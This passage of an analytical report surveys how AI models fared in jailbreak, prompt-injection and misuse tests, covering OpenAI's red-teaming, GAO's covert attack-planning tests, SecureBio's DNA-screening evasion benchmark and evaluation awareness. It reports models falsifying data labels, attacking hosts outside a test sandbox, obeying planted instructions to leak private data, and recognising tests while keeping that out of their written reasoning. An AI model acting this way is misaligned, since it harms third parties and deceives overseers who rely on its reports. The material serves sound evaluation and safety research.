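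One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours just to run the model under attack. That is about four fifths of the GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues counted for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, though the Olmo hours were on faster chips. The automated attackers could read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which ordinary users can't. Old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits on a cybersecurity benchmark. But new searches found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI then added countermeasures.

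Four private red-teaming companies also attacked the service, with feedback on which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it unlock behaviour the policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work well. This is encouraging, but some harmful requests may still have succeeded. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the companies spent, so the result can't be used to estimate how much effort an attack takes.

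The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, met much less resistance when it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It tested each service on one kind of attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that all four produced feasible planning information, two for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two for an attack on the electrical grid.

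Every service refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts at some point, but GAO's testers got around these safeguards with common techniques. Each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the information was viable. None of the information was new, but GAO judged that the chatbots had assembled in hours what would have taken a person weeks or months.

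GAO's results can't be used to rank the four companies, because the services worked on different attacks and the results table labels them only A to D. GAO also didn't give a success rate per attempt, so its results show only that determined testers could succeed, and fairly quickly. The "weeks or months" figure is hard to check because GAO didn't report the same task being given to people with only a search engine.

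Several things could explain why GAO succeeded where OpenAI's contractors found no qualifying jailbreak. GAO tested older models, months before Astra's release, and needed one usable plan rather than a jailbreak that works across many requests. The subject may also matter, because OpenAI's two-stage misuse monitor for Astra covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A plan for a conventional attack could fall outside those areas, and stopping it would then depend more on the model's own refusals.

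### The early GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026): OpenAI had seen regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted the refusal boundaries of both new models for high-risk requests. A newer and more capable model was therefore easier to jailbreak, at least before the adjustment. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

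SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found a related problem. One of its benchmarks asks an agent to evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results for several configurations:

| GPT-6.2 Astra configuration | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Early variant, biology classifiers off | 2.1% |
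| Updated variant, biology classifiers off | 100% |
| Three variants with production safeguards | 100% |
| Variant with no biological safeguards at all | 0% |

Earlier models that SecureBio had tested with the classifiers off, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on this benchmark. SecureBio reported the change to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. The model went on sale on 17 November.

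A test of the complete service would have missed the problem, because the production variants refused every request throughout, with classifiers blocking what the model would have answered. The model could also do the task. With all safeguards removed, it scored 69.8% on the benchmark, close to GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. For this class of request, the early variant therefore relied almost entirely on the classifiers. SecureBio notes that an attacker might get past them with a jailbreak, and that OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users.

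The early variant sometimes swapped the dangerous input for a harmless one and then helped with the rest. This resembles a safe completion, but SecureBio warns that such help could still apply to dangerous inputs. A judge that checked only whether the final output was dangerous might have passed these answers.

It is unclear how OpenAI restored the refusals in a week. It may have done more safety training, or it may have changed a setting, because it had trained GPT-6 Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary that it can make stricter for risky accounts. SecureBio describes its variants as sharing an underlying checkpoint and differing in their safeguards, which fits a change of setting somewhat better. If OpenAI did change a setting, even the refusal rate with classifiers off depends partly on how the developer configures the model.

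### Prompt injection

OpenAI trained Astra against prompt injection with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. On OpenAI's own GPT-Red tests, the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate per query fell by a factor of about 18.

The gain was smaller on an outside benchmark. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks, taken from its public competitions in early 2026, on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a given scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a third as much. If the attempts were independent and equally strong, the chance per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%.

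The two tests used different attacks and measured different things, so the factors of 18 and 3 aren't strictly comparable. But a model trained against GPT-Red should do especially well against it, so Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to other attacks, although Gray Swan's attacks were also older than the model and didn't adapt to it. Gray Swan also tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so its figure can't be attributed entirely to training.

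A third test in OpenAI's card shows that a near-perfect score on one kind of prompt injection doesn't guarantee a good score on another. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board containing unauthorised instructions, such as to disclose private information. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of the runs in which it found the board, even though the GPT-Red tests suggest that GPT-5.6 resisted indirect injections well. GPT-6 Sol followed them in 11% of runs, and Astra never did.

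### Claude and its system prompt

Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had the lowest attack success rate up to then on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. On tests of safety in coding and computer use, it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the next version as even more resistant to indirect prompt injection.

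Resistance to ordinary harmful requests did not improve along with resistance to planted instructions. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. As a coding or computer-use agent, it refused users' malicious tasks about as often as its recent predecessors.

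On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Mythos 5.1 runs with added safety instructions in its system prompt. These made up for some of the weakness by improving how it handled harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. Mythos 5 had gaps in some areas of child safety. Anthropic largely addressed them by updating the claude.ai system prompt while it worked on fixing them through training in later models.

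Fixing the system prompt first makes sense because a developer can change it in a day, while retraining takes much longer. But a business that builds its own product on the model writes its own system prompt, so it may not get the same protection. A score from claude.ai would overstate how safe the model is in such a product.

### How much of this is training?

The tests with safeguards off come closest to isolating the effect of training, but they still measure the combined effect of everything that went into the model. OpenAI describes changes to Astra's alignment ranging from what went into the pretraining data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning, along with adversarial training against jailbreaks. It doesn't publish results for a version of Astra that leaves out any one of these. Outsiders could see that DPO lowered resistance in Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, but they can't check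 whether something similar happened in Astra, or how much training on comparisons of better and worse answers contributed to its 97.3%.

Successive models are also hard to compare because a developer can shift its effort between layers of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that for GPT-5.6 the company concentrated on the system around the model, including classifiers that read its internal activations, and that for Astra it invested further in the model's own refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% on cybersecurity jailbreaks may therefore reflect a decision to catch those requests in the surrounding system. The increase to 91.5% is a real change in the model, but the protection of the whole service may have changed much less.

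OpenAI publishes one result that separates the effect of a model from the effect of its instructions. It gave agents realistic but ambiguously worded office tasks and counted how often they caused harm nobody asked for, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak. It ran each model with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy |
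|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

These are accidents, not attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to refusals. The rate falls by 15.8 points from the worst cell to the best. If the developer adds the policy first and then changes the model, the policy accounts for 10.8 points and the new model for 5.0. In the reverse order, the new model accounts for 15.4 points and the policy for 0.4. The model's share is therefore between 32% and 97%, even though all four figures are known. There is no single correct way to divide the credit because the two measures prevent many of the same accidents.

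Layers of protection against misuse can fail on the same requests. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of disguised harmful requests, and the model fails to refuse 5% of them. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of requests get through both. If the same disguises tend to get past both, the figure could be as high as 5%. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared mistakes less likely. Multiplying the two published failure rates doesn't show how well this works, because the calculation assumes the mistakes are independent.

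Access rules can matter more than any of the factors above. OpenAI offers a configuration called Daybreak Blue to vetted security professionals. In a test on writing programs that demonstrate a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks in its standard configuration and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5% even with this access. The 2.4% and 92% figures mostly reflect the account's level of access, so neither is a general compliance rate for Astra.

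### Models that recognise a test

Scores from any of these tests are less informative if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Developers usually look for this by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. OpenAI likens a test that prompts many such remarks to one whose questions the model saw during training.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. The model expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest effort. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment,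 because the model often expressed awareness of being tested and the time for testing was short.

OpenAI has some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain all of the improvement. It replayed about 54,000 tasks from its own staff's coding sessions and had a monitor flag harmful actions. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also mentioned the possibility of a test more often, in 9.6% of runs compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model mentioned this possibility, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags.

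This check only catches suspicions that the model writes down, and Astra can keep more out of its reasoning than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra followed instructions about what its written reasoning should look like 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without written reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics problems, up from 3.6 minutes. The institute notes that the problems may have been in the training data, which would inflate the time horizon. Still, a model like this could recognise a test without leaving any sign of it.

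Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The institute placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges that seemed to have internet access by accident. The model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it thought nothing was real, the 12% rate overstates the danger. The institute is running further experiments to find out whether that was the reason.

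Evaluation awareness seems to be growing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights Mowshowitz quotes. He expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he argues that similar scores for a newer model mean developers are losing ground. That worry is reasonable for tests of how an agent behaves in apparently unmonitored settings.

Models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, but this is probably a smaller worry for jailbreak tests. A real attacker can send exactly the same text as a tester, so a model that refuses a jailbreak because it looks like a test will also refuse the attacker who copies it. The risk lies in requests that don't look like a tester's, such as a long, ordinary conversation that gradually turns harmful. The gap between behavior in tests and in real use could be larger for agents, because simulated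 tools and invented companies contain clues that a real mailbox does not.
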